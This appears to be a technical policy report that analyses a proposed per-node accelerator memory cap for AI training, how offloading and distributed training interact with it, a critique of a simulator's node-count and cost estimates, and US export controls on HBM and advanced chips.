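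Wafer-scale processors, such as those made by Cerebras, are single chips the size of a dinner plate. They have no HBM and store data in about 44 GB of very fast on-chip memory, which an HBM-only rule would ignore. This omission hardly matters, because exceeding 1,280 GB would take 30 such chips, and their computing rate would be far above the compute limit. For large models, however, Cerebras stores the weights in separate memory units and sends them to the chip layer by layer. This external memory, like host memory, determines how large a model the system can train.

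### Training with the model state in host memory

Offloading means storing part of the model state in host memory instead of on the accelerator. *SuperOffload* (Lian, Ruwase and colleagues, 2025) describes how an earlier system, ZeRO-Offload, does this. The GPU keeps the 16-bit weights and does the forward and backward passes. It sends the gradients to the server's main processor, which stores the master weights and Adam's two averages, updates them, and sends new 16-bit weights back. The main processor is much slower than a GPU, but Adam needs only a few operations per parameter, however many tokens are in the batch.

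ZeRO-Offload keeps the weights on the GPU and moves the gradients and optimizer state to host memory, which reduces the GPU memory needed for model state from 16 bytes per parameter to about 2. Its successor, ZeRO-Infinity, can also move the weights to host memory or solid-state drives and fetch them when the GPU needs them.

Offloading can be slow, which is the traditional objection to it. Lian and colleagues measured ZeRO-Offload on the GH200 and found that the GPU was idle for 40% to 50% of each training step while it waited for the main processor to finish the update. Their system overlaps more of the two processors' work and was up to 2.5 times as fast as earlier offloading systems. It trained a model with 25 billion parameters on a single GH200, seven times the size possible without offloading, and one with 50 billion parameters on four. It was also faster than training without offloading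 at every model size they tested. These results may not carry over to other servers, since the GH200's link between GPU and main processor is about 14 times as fast as the one in a standard A100 server.

*MegaTrain* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) goes further and keeps everything except activations in host memory. The GPU receives one layer's weights, computes that layer and discards them, while the next layer's weights are being transferred. The GPU memory needed for weights therefore depends on the size of a single layer. When Yuan and colleagues increased the number of layers from 28 to 180, the GPU memory set aside for weights stayed at 3.83 GB.

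They tested single GPUs and compared MegaTrain with ZeRO-3, the stage 3 method, set to offload to host memory:

| GPU and host memory | Model size | MegaTrain (TFLOP/s) | Share of the GPU's peak rate | ZeRO-3 with offloading (TFLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100, 600 GB | 7 billion | 128 | 41% | 36 |
| A100, 600 GB | 14 billion | 122 | 39% | 10 |
| A100, 600 GB | 32 billion | 114 | 37% | Out of memory |
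| GH200, 480 GB | 14 billion | 264 | 27% | 143 |
| GH200, 480 GB | 32 billion | Over 250 | 25% | Out of memory |
| RTX A6000, 251 GB | 14 billion | 57 | 37% | Out of memory |
| RTX 3090, 251 GB | 14 billion | 30 | 21% | Out of memory |

For comparison, Meta's H100s ran at 41% of their peak rate when training Llama 3.1-405B, although each also had to communicate with thousands of others. The largest model in the MegaTrain tests was a mixture of experts with 120 billion parameters, which ran on one H200 with 1.5 TB of host memory.

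These results need some caution. Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned existing models on maths problems rather than training any from scratch. They call their method "full precision", but it stores the weights in 16 bits without a 32-bit master copy, which reduces the model state to 12 bytes per parameter. Even at that size, a 14-billion-parameter model needs 168 GB, but they report only 104 GB of host memory in use on the RTX 3090 machine, so the memory measurements may be incomplete.

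Offloading removes a single GPU's memory constraint but not its compute constraint. At 250 TFLOP/s, the GPU would need more than 15 years to train a 32-billion-parameter model on 20 tokens per parameter.

### What offloading would do to a capped node

Compute constrains a node with sixteen H100s much less than it does a single GPU. At 2 bytes per parameter, the weights of Llama 3.1-405B take up 810 GB, leaving 470 GB of the node's 1,280 GB for activations and temporary data. Offloading the other 14 bytes per parameter would take 5.7 TB of host memory. Yuan and colleagues give 2 to 4 TB as the usual host memory of an H200 server, so two well-equipped servers would have enough. One capped node could then hold a replica that otherwise needs six nodes.

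At the $5 to $12 per GB that Yuan and colleagues quote, 5.7 TB of host memory would cost between $28,000 and $68,000, compared with $400,000 for the sixteen H100s.

The time the node would lose depends on how often it updates the weights. At the rate Meta achieved, sixteen H100s take a little over six minutes to process a million tokens with a model of this size. Updating the weights with Adam means reading and writing about 28 bytes per parameter, or 11 TB in total. Two servers, each with 200 GB/s of host memory bandwidth, would together need roughly half a minute for this. If the GPUs wait during each update, training takes about 8% longer with batches of a million tokens and about 30% longer with batches of 250,000. These are rough estimates, and nobody has published a test at this scale.

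Practical experience also suggests that the overhead of offloading depends mainly on batch size. In the documentation for its reinforcement learning software, Prime Intellect describes the overhead of offloading the optimizer as "barely noticeable", because each update combines many small batches, but notes that it is higher in pretraining. Offloading the weights and gradients as well makes training significantly slower, and the company advises against it in most cases.

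At least one system for training over the internet already uses offloading by default. Pluralis' documentation page *Memory & Communication* describes a default setup that stores Adam's two averages in system memory and keeps the weights and gradients on the GPU, all in 32 bits. This requires 24 GB of GPU memory and 80 GB of system memory for each GPU.

Pluralis-8B shows why offloading helps. The last of its seven stages has 2.73 billion parameters, compared with 0.9 billion in each of the middle stages. That stage's weights and gradients take up about 22 GB, just within the limit of a 24 GB card. Without offloading, the averages would add another 22 GB.

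If host memory doesn't count, a cap on accelerator memory restricts model size much less than Rahman's figure of 91 billion parameters per node suggests. Lowering the cap would not solve the problem. Regulators would have to set it below 160 GB, the memory of two H100s, to keep the 16-bit weights of an 80-billion-parameter model from fitting on the GPUs. Even then, methods like MegaTrain could work, because they don't keep the weights on the GPU.

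### Whether the rule should count host memory

Regulators could add host memory to the total, but this would affect many ordinary machines. If the limit stayed at 1,280 GB, a server with eight H100s and 2 TB of host memory would have 2,640 GB and would need to register. So would the server on which Yuan and colleagues tested a single H200. For anyone with standard training servers, counting host memory would in effect lower the compute limit from sixteen H100s to fewer than eight. A site with computers like those Pluralis requires could have 12 GPUs instead of 53.

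The rule would also have to specify which machines' memory counts. Companies use servers with terabytes of memory for databases and other work unrelated to AI, often in the same building as a few GPUs. Counting only the memory in servers that contain accelerators would exempt those other servers, but it would also exempt a memory pool like the one in CloudMatrix384 if the pool were in a separate cabinet.

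A higher limit for the combined total would exempt most ordinary owners but would allow larger models. Two H100 servers, each with 2 TB of host memory, have 5,280 GB altogether. A limit high enough to exempt them would let a single node hold the model state of a model with 330 billion parameters, more than the 240 billion that Rahman calculates for fifty A100s without any memory limit. It would still stop an owner from adding enough host memory for a model with 405 billion parameters or more, but it would not restore the limit of about 91 billion.

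Regulators could also count host memory toward the combined limit only at sites with more than, say, eight H100-equivalents of computing power. A workstation with one GPU and 1.5 TB of host memory can hold a large model but would need decades to train it, so there is little reason to register it. The threshold would exempt single-GPU machines and most individual A100 servers, which have about 2.5 H100-equivalents each. Most sites with between eight and sixteen H100s would still have to register, because their servers normally come with several terabytes of host memory.

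Host memory is also harder to track. HBM is part of the accelerator's package, so a regulator can work out how much each owner has from a register of chips by type and quantity. Host memory comes in modules that a technician can add or replace in minutes, and owners buy them for all kinds of computers. A rule that includes host memory would need regular checks of individual servers, and owners could respond by moving some of the model state to solid-state drives, as ZeRO-Infinity already allows. This would take longer because drives run at 5 to 14 GB/s, compared with about 200 GB/s for host memory, but a large batch spreads the extra time over more tokens, as it does for host memory.

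## The published estimate of how much a cap raises node counts and cost

The claim that a memory cap requires about five times as many nodes comes from a simulator that Rahman built. His paper reports in one sentence that, for networks of unregistered nodes, the cap reduces the largest model that fits on one node from 240 billion to roughly 91 billion parameters, multiplies the number of nodes needed for equal model quality by about five, and makes a model trained with 10^25 FLOP roughly 50% more expensive. The paper's tables list only networks without the cap, so checking these figures requires working backwards from the results it does give.

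### How the simulator works

The simulator's user sets the hardware in each node, the number of nodes, their internet speed, the model's size and the length of the run. Either each node holds a full replica of the model or several nodes share one as a pipeline. The replicas train with DiLoCo and exchange compressed updates, and the simulator estimates how much useful training the run achieves. In the paper's main results, every connection carries 100 megabits per second and training lasts 740 days.

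That is much longer than companies train today. Someone who starts later can use better chips, better algorithms and a bigger budget, so a run that takes too long will be overtaken by one that began after it. Rahman uses an older formula for the longest run that still makes sense:

$$T = \frac{1}{g_H + g_S + g_I}$$

The three terms are the yearly growth rates of computing power per dollar, algorithmic efficiency and spending on AI. The current rates are 1.37-fold, 3-fold and 3.5-fold, which give a limit of about four and a half months. Rahman assumes that the draft treaty would slow them to 1.06-fold, 1.5-fold and 1.03-fold, which would raise the limit to 740 days.

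When each node holds a full replica, the published results fit two simple formulas:

$$C_{\text{local}} = n \times R \times U \times T \times \eta \qquad C_{\text{quality}} = \chi \times C_{\text{local}}$$

n is the number of nodes, R is the peak rate of one node and U is the utilization, which works out to 40%. The factor η accounts for the efficiency lost because the network has many replicas that exchange compressed updates only occasionally. The result, C_local, is what Rahman calls local-equivalent compute, the amount of compute that would achieve the same training progress at a single site. Correcting C_local for overtraining with the factor χ gives the quality-adjusted compute.

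For example, the cheapest network that reaches 10^25 FLOP has 34 nodes with 16 GH200 chips each. In 740 days, these perform

$$34 \times 3.17 \times 10^{16} \times 0.4 \times 6.39 \times 10^{7} \approx 2.8 \times 10^{25}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

Multiplying this by the efficiency factor of 0.37 gives a local-equivalent compute of 10^25 operations. The 160-billion-parameter model is also overtrained sevenfold, and multiplying by a further 0.625 to account for that leaves 6.4 × 10^24. An efficient run at a single site could have produced an equally good model with less than a quarter of the operations.

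The paper's main results, all without the memory cap, are as follows:

| Local-equivalent compute (FLOP) | Chips per node | Nodes | Parameters | Quality-adjusted compute (FLOP) | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 × 10^24 (just above the treaty's ban) | 16 H100s | 2 | 91 billion | 1.3 × 10^24 | $1.6 million |
| 3.4 × 10^24 (DeepSeek-V3) | 16 GH200s | 7 | 160 billion | 3.3 × 10^24 | $6.3 million |
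| 1.0 × 10^25 | 16 GH200s | 34 | 160 billion | 6.4 × 10^24 | $30.7 million |
| 2.1 × 10^25 (GPT-4) | 16 GH200s | 101 | 160 billion | 7.8 × 10^24 | $91.3 million |
| 3.8 × 10^25 (Llama 3.1-405B) | 50 A100s | 625 | 250 billion | 1.2 × 10^25 | $441 million |
| 6.6 × 10^25 (GPT-5) | 16 H100s | 2,880 | 180 billion | 1.9 × 10^25 | $2.32 billion |
| 1.0 × 10^26 | 16 H100s | 4,706 | 180 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 | $3.80 billion |

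Model quality improves much more slowly than the compute in the first column grows. Going from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP raises the hardware cost 124-fold but raises quality-adjusted compute only a little more than threefold.

In the last two rows, two nodes share each replica, which makes room for a larger model but greatly slows the chips. At 40% utilization, 4,706 nodes would perform 3.8 × 10^27 FLOP in 740 days, but the other figures in that row imply about 2.5 × 10^26, a fifteenth as much. For the rest of the time, the chips are presumably idle until activations arrive over the 100-megabit connections.

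The model sizes correspond to about 14 bytes of node memory per parameter for H100s and GH200s, which can train in 8-bit arithmetic, and 16 for A100s, which can't. Fifty A100s have 4,000 GB in total, enough for 250 billion parameters (Rahman's text says 240 billion). Sixteen A100s would hold only 80 billion, so the 91 billion figure for a capped node applies to H100s.

### Which networks the factor of five compares

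Rahman's two main numbers are consistent if the owner uses A100s with and without the cap. Replacing each node of 50 A100s with five nodes of 16 means buying 80 chips instead of 50. That is 60% more chips, which is close to his cost increase of roughly 50%.

Dividing the same A100s among nodes of 16 instead of 50 requires 3.1 times as many nodes, even with no loss of efficiency. The remaining factor of 1.6 in the fivefold increase must come from efficiency that smaller nodes lose to things like more replicas, more overtraining or slow pipelines. The paper reports only the combined effect of these losses, so it is unclear how much each contributes.

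But A100s aren't the cheapest choice at 10^25 FLOP, the level for which Rahman gives the cost increase. According to his results, 34 nodes with GH200s would be the cheapest. The table below shows what five times as many nodes would mean for different combinations of chips.

| Node without the cap | Node under the cap | Increase in nodes for the same peak rate | Further increase needed to reach five | Chip cost with five times the nodes |
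|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 A100s | 16 A100s | 3.1× | 1.6× | 1.6× |
| 16 GH200s | 8 GH200s | 2× | 2.5× | 2.5× |
| 16 GH200s | 16 H100s | 1× | 5× | 4.5× |
| 50 A100s | 16 H100s | 0.5× | 10× | 5.7× |

Only the first combination gives a cost increase near 50%. If Rahman used it, he compared the capped network with an A100 network that wasn't the cheapest available, and the increase over the cheapest one would be larger.

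The published results allow a rough test of the third combination, in which the owner replaces GH200s with H100s. The target is to match the quality-adjusted compute of the 34 GH200 nodes, 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP. If every H100 node holds its own 91-billion-parameter replica, the network apparently can't reach this at 100 megabits per second, however many nodes it has. Each additional node adds effective compute but also overtraining, and by extrapolation the quality-adjusted total levels off at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

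Pairs of nodes that share a 180-billion-parameter model could reach the target. Judging by the last two rows of the main results, this would take 200 to 400 nodes, depending on how much efficiency improves with fewer replicas. That is 6 to 12 times as many nodes as without the cap, at 5 to 10 times the hardware cost. An owner could reduce the cost by using slower chips, since fast ones would mostly wait for data. Still, a fivefold increase in nodes looks plausible or even low, while a 50% increase in cost is hard to reproduce.

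### Why the April post gave a higher cost

MIRI's April post said that the cap "nearly doubles" the cost, while the paper gives an increase of 50%. Neither the paper nor MIRI's page for it explains the difference. MIRI's summary for the July workshop leaves out both cost figures and the factor of five.

The two figures may refer to different models, since the paper specifies 10^25 FLOP and the post says only "frontier-scale". Rahman also raised the simulator's assumed compression of node updates from 16-fold to 150-fold, after the developers of Covenant-72B achieved 146-fold in March. If he made that change between the post and the paper, it could have lowered the estimated cost of networks with many small nodes.

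The estimate leaves out premises and staff, the costs that rise most directly with the number of sites. The hardware costs in its main results are about twice the price of the chips, presumably to cover the rest of the servers. At that ratio, a node with 50 A100s costs about $700,000 and one with 16 about $230,000, so replacing the larger nodes with five times as many smaller ones raises hardware costs by a little over 60%. If each site also had fixed costs of $50,000 over the two years, the increase would be 85%, which is close to doubling. There is no sign that MIRI calculated its April figure this way, but the increase would probably be above 50% if all costs were counted.

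The post also said that a network would need "tens of thousands of nodes". The largest network in the paper's tables has 4,706 nodes and already complies with the memory cap.

### Where the cap makes no difference

According to the simulator, the cheapest way to exceed the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP is with two nodes of 16 H100s. Each node has exactly 1,280 GB, so neither would have to register under the amendment. A single node would fall just short of the limit, with about 8 × 10^23 FLOP in 740 days. The cap makes almost no difference to quality, because 91 billion parameters is close to the optimal size for that much compute, and the quality factor is 0.98. The amendment is meant to prevent undeclared training, but it would not prevent the smallest runs that the treaty would ban.

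Faster connections have a similar effect at 10^25 FLOP:

| Connection speed | Chips per node | Nodes | Parameters | Quality-adjusted compute (FLOP) | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 Mbit/s | 16 GH200s | 34 | 160 billion | 6.4 × 10^24 | $30.7 million |
| 300 Mbit/s | 16 H100s | 23 | 91 billion | 4.5 × 10^24 | $18.6 million |
| 1 Gbit/s | 16 H100s | 16 | 91 billion | 5.7 × 10^24 | $12.9 million |

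With faster connections, replicas can synchronize more often and lose less efficiency, so the GH200's larger memory is no longer worth its higher price. Sixteen GH200s cost about 12% more than sixteen H100s and have the same computing rate. The cheapest networks at 300 megabits and 1 gigabit per second already comply with the cap. But the simulator ranks networks by their cost at 10^25 FLOP of local-equivalent compute, and both of these produce a worse model than the GH200 network, so an owner who cared about quality might still want more memory.

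The cap may raise node counts and cost even at 10^26 FLOP, where the network in the main results again has 16 H100s per node. That network suggests that the cap matters only for runs between about 3 × 10^24 and 4 × 10^25 FLOP, but another of the paper's results suggests that it may not be the cheapest option. With connections of only 10 megabits per second, 3,082 nodes of 16 GH200s reach 10^25 FLOP for $2.79 billion. Their chips run at about 0.4% of their peak rate because they are almost always waiting for data. Connections ten times as fast should therefore allow about ten times as much training, or 10^26 FLOP, for the same $2.79 billion. The H100 network costs $3.80 billion. If this reasoning is right, complying with the cap at 10^26 FLOP takes about 50% more nodes and raises the cost by more than a third.

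The difference is larger at equal quality. Two GH200 nodes can share a model with 310 billion parameters instead of 180 billion, so they waste less compute on overtraining. By the same rough calculation, about 900 GH200 nodes would match the quality of the 4,706 H100 nodes and cost about $800 million. By this estimate, the cap again raises the number of nodes by a factor of five, but now raises the cost by nearly the same factor. This may overstate the cap's effect, because owners of capped nodes could split a larger model among three or four nodes.

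For anyone who wants the best model rather than the most compute, the cap therefore seems to have no effect near 10^24 FLOP and a growing effect above that, so a single factor of five can't describe its effect across this range.

### How far the simulator extrapolates

Rahman based the main efficiency factors on experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 replicas. He extends them to models 10 to 300 times as large and up to 250 times as many replicas. He considers it well established that distributed training can exceed the compute thresholds in existing and proposed rules, but sees substantial uncertainty in the exact values above 10^26 FLOP.

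He also says the extrapolations are usually pessimistic about distributed training, and other estimates support this. The simulator's efficiency factor of 0.37 for 34 replicas means the network needs 2.7 times as much compute as a single site. The formula that Charles and colleagues fitted to their DiLoCo experiments gives 2.3 for the same number. For 625 replicas, the simulator gives a factor of 6.6 and the formula gives 4.6, while Epoch AI expects a factor of only 6 for 10,000 nodes. The simulator applies a 20% loss even with two replicas, although Charles and colleagues found no loss in that case for their larger models. The comparison isn't exact, since the simulator's factor also covers less frequent exchanges and compression.

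Overestimating the harm from additional replicas exaggerates the effect of the cap, because a capped network of A100s has more replicas than an uncapped one. If additional replicas do little harm, the number of nodes would rise by a factor closer to 3.1, the increase due to node size alone.

Covenant-72B, the largest test so far, supports the simulator's assumptions about computing time and compression. Rahman says it also matched LLaMA-2-70B with far fewer training tokens, which he takes as confirmation of his predictions for models of that size. That comparison is weaker evidence, because the two models also differ in other ways. The run had at most 20 participants per round, so it can't confirm the simulator's predictions for hundreds or thousands of replicas.

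### Converting compute into quality

The factor of five assumes equal model quality, so it depends on how much overtraining harms a model. Rahman acknowledges that the scaling formula behind his conversion is uncertain at this size and could be wrong in either direction. He writes that this doesn't affect node counts, because they depend only on local-equivalent compute. That is true of his tables, which list the nodes needed for a given amount of compute, but the uncertainty does affect the factor of five.

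For a 91-billion-parameter model at 10^25 FLOP, the loss is 40% with the later replication's values and zero with the original values from Hoffmann and colleagues.

The simulator also seems to count some losses twice. In the results for faster connections, the 23-node and 16-node networks train models of the same size with about the same local-equivalent compute, but the quality factor is 0.45 for 23 nodes and 0.54 for 16. They differ because the simulator calculates overtraining from all the tokens a network processes, including those whose benefit it has already subtracted through the efficiency factor. Training the same model at a single site with 10^25 FLOP would give a quality factor of about 0.6.

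Without this double counting, about 100 nodes with 16 H100s each, each node holding its own replica, could match the 34 GH200 nodes at 100 megabits per second. That is about three times as many nodes, compared with 6 to 12 times under the simulator's present method.

Rahman himself thinks the quality adjustment is too harsh for modest overtraining, which developers often choose on purpose. A developer who would have chosen a 91-billion-parameter model anyway loses nothing when the cap rules out a larger one. This argument applies to models trained on a few times the optimal amount of data, but hardly to the model in the last row of the main results, which is trained on 51 times the optimal amount.

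### Pipelines over slow connections

Owners of capped nodes can avoid overtraining by splitting a larger model into pipeline stages, but pipelines are the least tested part of the simulator. Under conservative assumptions about the errors from compressing activations, an eight-stage pipeline keeps only 56% of its efficiency. Rahman calculates that a network of 2,000 nodes would have 49% less quality-adjusted compute under these assumptions than under his best guess.

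The pipelines in his main results have only two stages, so they have only one transfer between stages. If the 44% loss with eight stages compounds evenly over seven transfers, a single transfer causes a loss of about 8%. Compression errors therefore matter less for these networks than the time their chips spend waiting.

Better compression would reduce the waiting. The two-stage networks in the simulator run at about 7% of normal speed, compared with 63% for Pluralis-8B. Nobody has tested the Pluralis method on a model with 180 billion parameters, but if it worked at that size, the same amount of training would take far fewer nodes and the cap would lose much of its effect.

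### Data, model design and memory

The simulator assumes that developers never run out of training text. Rahman mentions this as one of three assumptions that favour the developer, and says that the largest runs would need tens of trillions of different tokens. His results imply more than that. The network at 10^26 FLOP performs about 2.5 × 10^26 operations on a 180-billion-parameter model, which takes

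$$\frac{2.5 \times 10^{26}}{6 \times 180 \times 10^{9}} \approx 2.3 \times 10^{14}\ \text{tokens},$$

or about 230 trillion. Meta trained Llama 3.1-405B on 15.6 trillion. A developer without that much text would have to repeat it, and repeated text teaches a model less each time.

A shortage of data would make the cap more effective than the simulator predicts. A smaller model needs more text to use the same amount of compute, so developers who train smaller models because of the cap would run out of text sooner.

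The published networks also appear to train only dense models, since the overtraining figures fit C = 6ND with all parameters active. The network that matches DeepSeek-V3's compute trains a dense model with 160 billion parameters, whereas DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture of experts with 671 billion. At 14 bytes per parameter, one replica of DeepSeek-V3 would fill five nodes with 16 GH200s each or eight capped nodes. Mixture-of-experts models perform better for the same compute but need much more memory, so the cap might hinder them more than it hinders the models in the simulator.

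Using less accelerator memory per parameter would have the opposite effect. The limit of 91 billion parameters assumes 14 bytes per parameter, all stored on the accelerators. FP8-LM would raise the limit to 213 billion, and moving the optimizer's values to host memory might raise it to 405 billion. Either change would remove most of the overtraining and reduce the need for pipelines, but the same number of A100s would still require extra nodes.

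Rahman's other two favourable assumptions are that all nodes finish their work at the same time and that developers are willing to train for two years. He expects known methods for handling late or failed nodes to solve the timing problem. On training length, he writes that even in six months the networks would exceed the relevant thresholds "by wide margins". This can't apply to the networks that only just reach a threshold in 740 days, since they would complete about a quarter of the training in six months. To finish in that time, they would need more than four times as many nodes, because efficiency falls as replicas are added.

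### Other estimates

Nobody outside MIRI appears to have published an estimate of how a memory cap would change the number of nodes. Within MIRI, Barnett takes the idea from Rahman's paper and adds no figures of his own. *Introducing the distributed training interactive simulator* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2024) describes an earlier tool that models training in GPU clusters under ideal conditions. *Is a pause enforceable?*, a post about a paper from July 2026, covers the related question of how large hidden computing capacity must be before governments can detect it.

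Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) tested one part of the simulation on a small scale in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on two servers with two A100s each. With DiLoCo and 500 steps between exchanges, traffic between the servers fell from more than 10 TB to about 100 GB. This supports the assumption that replicas can train with very little communication, but a test with two replicas doesn't measure the losses with hundreds. The test also isn't fully independent, since Aaron Scher of MIRI supervised the project.

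Those losses remain the main unknown. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes an earlier assessment that it is "unclear to what extent low-communication training can keep up with the frontier". A run with a few hundred replicas, each holding a model of about 90 billion parameters, would test the simulator under the conditions that matter most to the estimate for the cap. The largest open run so far used a model nearly that size but had fewer than a tenth as many replicas.

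## Memory limits in export controls

No government limits how much memory an owner may keep at one site. The closest rules are US export controls, which since December 2024 have restricted sales to China of HBM and of chips that read their memory quickly. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Department of Commerce, writes and enforces them. BIS has found workable ways to define and test a chip's memory, but its rules limit speed and supply rather than the number of gigabytes.

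### Capacity, bandwidth and supply

Capacity is the number of gigabytes a chip can hold, while bandwidth is the number of gigabytes that move between the memory and the processor each second. HBM is valuable mainly for its bandwidth. Silicon Almanac's *Chips on chips* compares an ordinary DDR5 memory module, which has 64 data lines and moves 51.2 GB per second, with a stack of HBM4, which has 2,048 lines and moves up to 2,048 GB per second. Supply is the number of stacks that a company or country can buy or make, regardless of their capacity or bandwidth.

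Bandwidth chiefly limits text generation. A model produces one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read all the active weights from memory. For a single user, the highest possible speed is therefore

$$\text{tokens per second} = \frac{\text{memory bandwidth}}{\text{size of the active weights}}$$

The table applies this to a dense model with 70 billion 8-bit parameters, which takes up 70 GB. The last column shows how many chips it takes to hold the 6,480 GB of model state that Llama 3.1-405B needs in training.

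| Chip | Memory (GB) | Bandwidth (GB/s) | 16-bit rate (TFLOP/s) | Tokens per second for one user | Chips to hold one 405B replica |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H20 | 96 | 4,000 | 148 | 57 | 68 |
| NVIDIA H100 | 80 | 3,350 | 990 | 48 | 81 |
| NVIDIA H200 | 141 | 4,800 | 990 | 69 | 46 |
| AMD MI325X | 256 | 6,000 | 1,307 | 86 | 26 |
| NVIDIA B200 | 192 | 8,000 | 2,250 | 114 | 34 |

The H20 generates text for one user faster than the H100, although its processor is less than a sixth as fast. This advantage disappears when the chips serve many users at once, because each chip can then read a weight once and use it for all of them. If the memory that each conversation takes up is ignored, the processor becomes the bottleneck at about 37 simultaneous users on the H20 and about 300 on the H100.

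Training resembles the case with many users. One sequence in Meta's run had 8,192 tokens, so a chip could use a weight thousands of times each time it read it. Capacity matters more than bandwidth in training because it determines how many chips or nodes must share each replica. Reinforcement learning is a partial exception, since the model generates large amounts of text to learn from, and generating it depends on bandwidth.

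### The December 2024 controls on HBM

The first of these rules, which BIS (2024) put into effect on 2 December of that year, added HBM to the list of controlled goods. The technical measure is memory bandwidth density:

$$\text{density} = \frac{\text{bandwidth of the stack (GB/s)}}{\text{area of the stack (mm}^2)}$$

Exporting memory with a bandwidth density above 2 GB/s per square millimetre to China or other countries under a US arms embargo requires a licence. All HBM in production when the rule was issued exceeded this threshold. A stack of HBM2E, the generation used in Huawei's Ascend 910C, delivers up to 460 GB/s from about 110 square millimetres, or 4.2 GB/s per square millimetre. Graphics memory (GDDR) is far below the threshold. A GDDR6 chip that delivers 64 GB/s in a 12 by 14 millimetre package has a density of 0.4 GB/s per square millimetre.

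The formula does not include capacity, so it treats 8 GB and 24 GB stacks alike if they have the same speed and area. The control covers only memory sold separately. HBM already mounted beside a processor falls under the rules for the finished chip.

Thompson Hine's *BIS Seeks to Further Strengthen Export Controls Targeting China's Advanced Semiconductor Industry* explains that the control also covers foreign-made HBM through a "foreign direct product" rule, which applies US law to goods made abroad with US technology. Without that rule, the control would have achieved little, because most HBM comes from South Korea.

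Under an exception described in Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024), companies from the United States and allied countries may ship memory with a density below 3.3 directly to packaging sites in the restricted countries. The Next Platform's *US Curbs HBM Exports To China*, an early commentary, wrongly gives 3.3 as the general limit, which makes the rule look looser than it is.

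BIS has not loosened this control since. Its latest major rule, from November 2026, deals mostly with finished chips, and its new restrictions on data centres do not cover separate HBM.

### The January 2025 foundry rule

Six weeks later, BIS (2025) turned to the factories that make chips for other companies. A foundry often can't tell what a customer will do with a chip, so the rule makes it presume that any advanced logic chip is a restricted data-centre accelerator. The foundry or the company that packages the chip can overcome this presumption, for example by showing that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors. (An H100 has 80 billion.)

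HBM affects how many transistors a chip may have. If an approved packaging company confirmed that the product contained no HBM, the limit was to rise to 35 billion transistors in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. Advanced phone and laptop processors have more transistors every year but don't normally use HBM, whereas most data-centre accelerators do. Checking for HBM is therefore an easy way to test what a chip is for. A packaging company can hardly overlook HBM, but the test doesn't measure how much memory there is.

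BIS narrowed these routes before the higher limits took effect. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (BIS, 2026), in force since 19 November 2026, leaves fewer ways to overcome the presumption for designers in countries that need a licence for advanced chips. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026) reports that the change sharply reduces the fast track through approved packaging companies and aims to stop Chinese companies from obtaining chips through shell companies elsewhere. The designer's identity now matters more. *Controls In The Cloud* (Holland & Knight, 2026) notes that foundries and packagers need a licence to transfer restricted chips anywhere in the world unless BIS's rules class the designer as approved or authorized.

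### The April 2025 licence requirement for the H20

NVIDIA had designed the H20 around rules that measured only computing power. BIS expresses this as total processing performance (TPP), a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each value. The H20's TPP is 148 × 16 = 2,368, just below 2,400, one of the thresholds BIS set in 2023. Those thresholds did not limit memory or bandwidth, so NVIDIA could give the chip more of both than an H100 has.

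In April 2025, the US government told NVIDIA that it needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth (the speed of its links to other chips) or a combination of the two. The government notified individual companies rather than publishing a rule, and AMD received a similar requirement for its MI308. NVIDIA wrote off $4.5 billion in its next quarterly results, mostly for stock and purchase commitments it could no longer use.

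Outsiders had to work out the exact limit. In May 2025, the investment bank Jefferies put it at 1,700 to 1,800 GB/s of memory bandwidth, but Reuters reported in August that it was 1,400 GB/s. The lower figure is more convincing because NVIDIA's next chip for China, the RTX 6000D, had a bandwidth of 1,398 GB/s. NVIDIA lowered the bandwidth by using GDDR instead of HBM. The card reportedly had 84 GB of memory, compared with 96 GB for the H20, so the limit cut bandwidth by 65% but capacity by only 12.5%.

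This would have been a mild restriction on training, at least in terms of memory. It was much more severe for text generation, where the maximum speed for one user falls in proportion to bandwidth.

The government agreed to license the H20 again in July 2025, but NVIDIA sold only about $50 million worth in the quarter that ended in October. It blamed politics and Chinese competition for the low sales.

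### The January 2026 rule for H200-class chips

In December 2025, President Trump announced that NVIDIA and AMD could sell more powerful chips to China in return for a 25% fee, according to JD Supra. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into practice on 15 January. Exporters still need a licence, but if a chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s, BIS now decides case by case instead of presuming that it will refuse. The H20, H200 and MI325X qualify. The B200, with a TPP of 36,000 and 8,000 GB/s of bandwidth, exceeds both limits.

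The April limit of 1,400 determined whether a company needed a licence at all, while the new limit of 6,500 determines how BIS treats the application. Even so, the United States went from blocking a chip because of its memory bandwidth to considering sales of chips with more bandwidth.

Exporters have to declare how much memory is packaged with the chip, and an independent laboratory in the United States has to confirm that figure on a sample from each shipment, but the rule doesn't limit the amount. As a result, the MI325X qualifies with 256 GB, while the B200, which has 192 GB, does not. A developer could hold a replica of Llama 3.1-405B on fewer MI325Xs, which BIS may license, than B200s, which it would normally refuse.

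Exporters must also certify that sales to China won't delay US orders, and that the total computing power shipped there is no more than half of what US customers have received in the same product. BIS measures this second limit in total processing performance (TPP), not gigabytes of memory. An MI325X therefore counts 32% more toward its product's limit than an H200 does toward its own, although it has 82% more memory.

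It is unclear how much the new policy has increased sales. When BIS released the rule, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026) noted that David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, had said China was "rejecting" the H200.

In November 2026, BIS extended its controls to chips that stay outside China but serve Chinese customers. Exporters need a licence to supply any foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that BIS adds up the chips at sites that work together, so an operator can't avoid the threshold by splitting chips among linked data centres.

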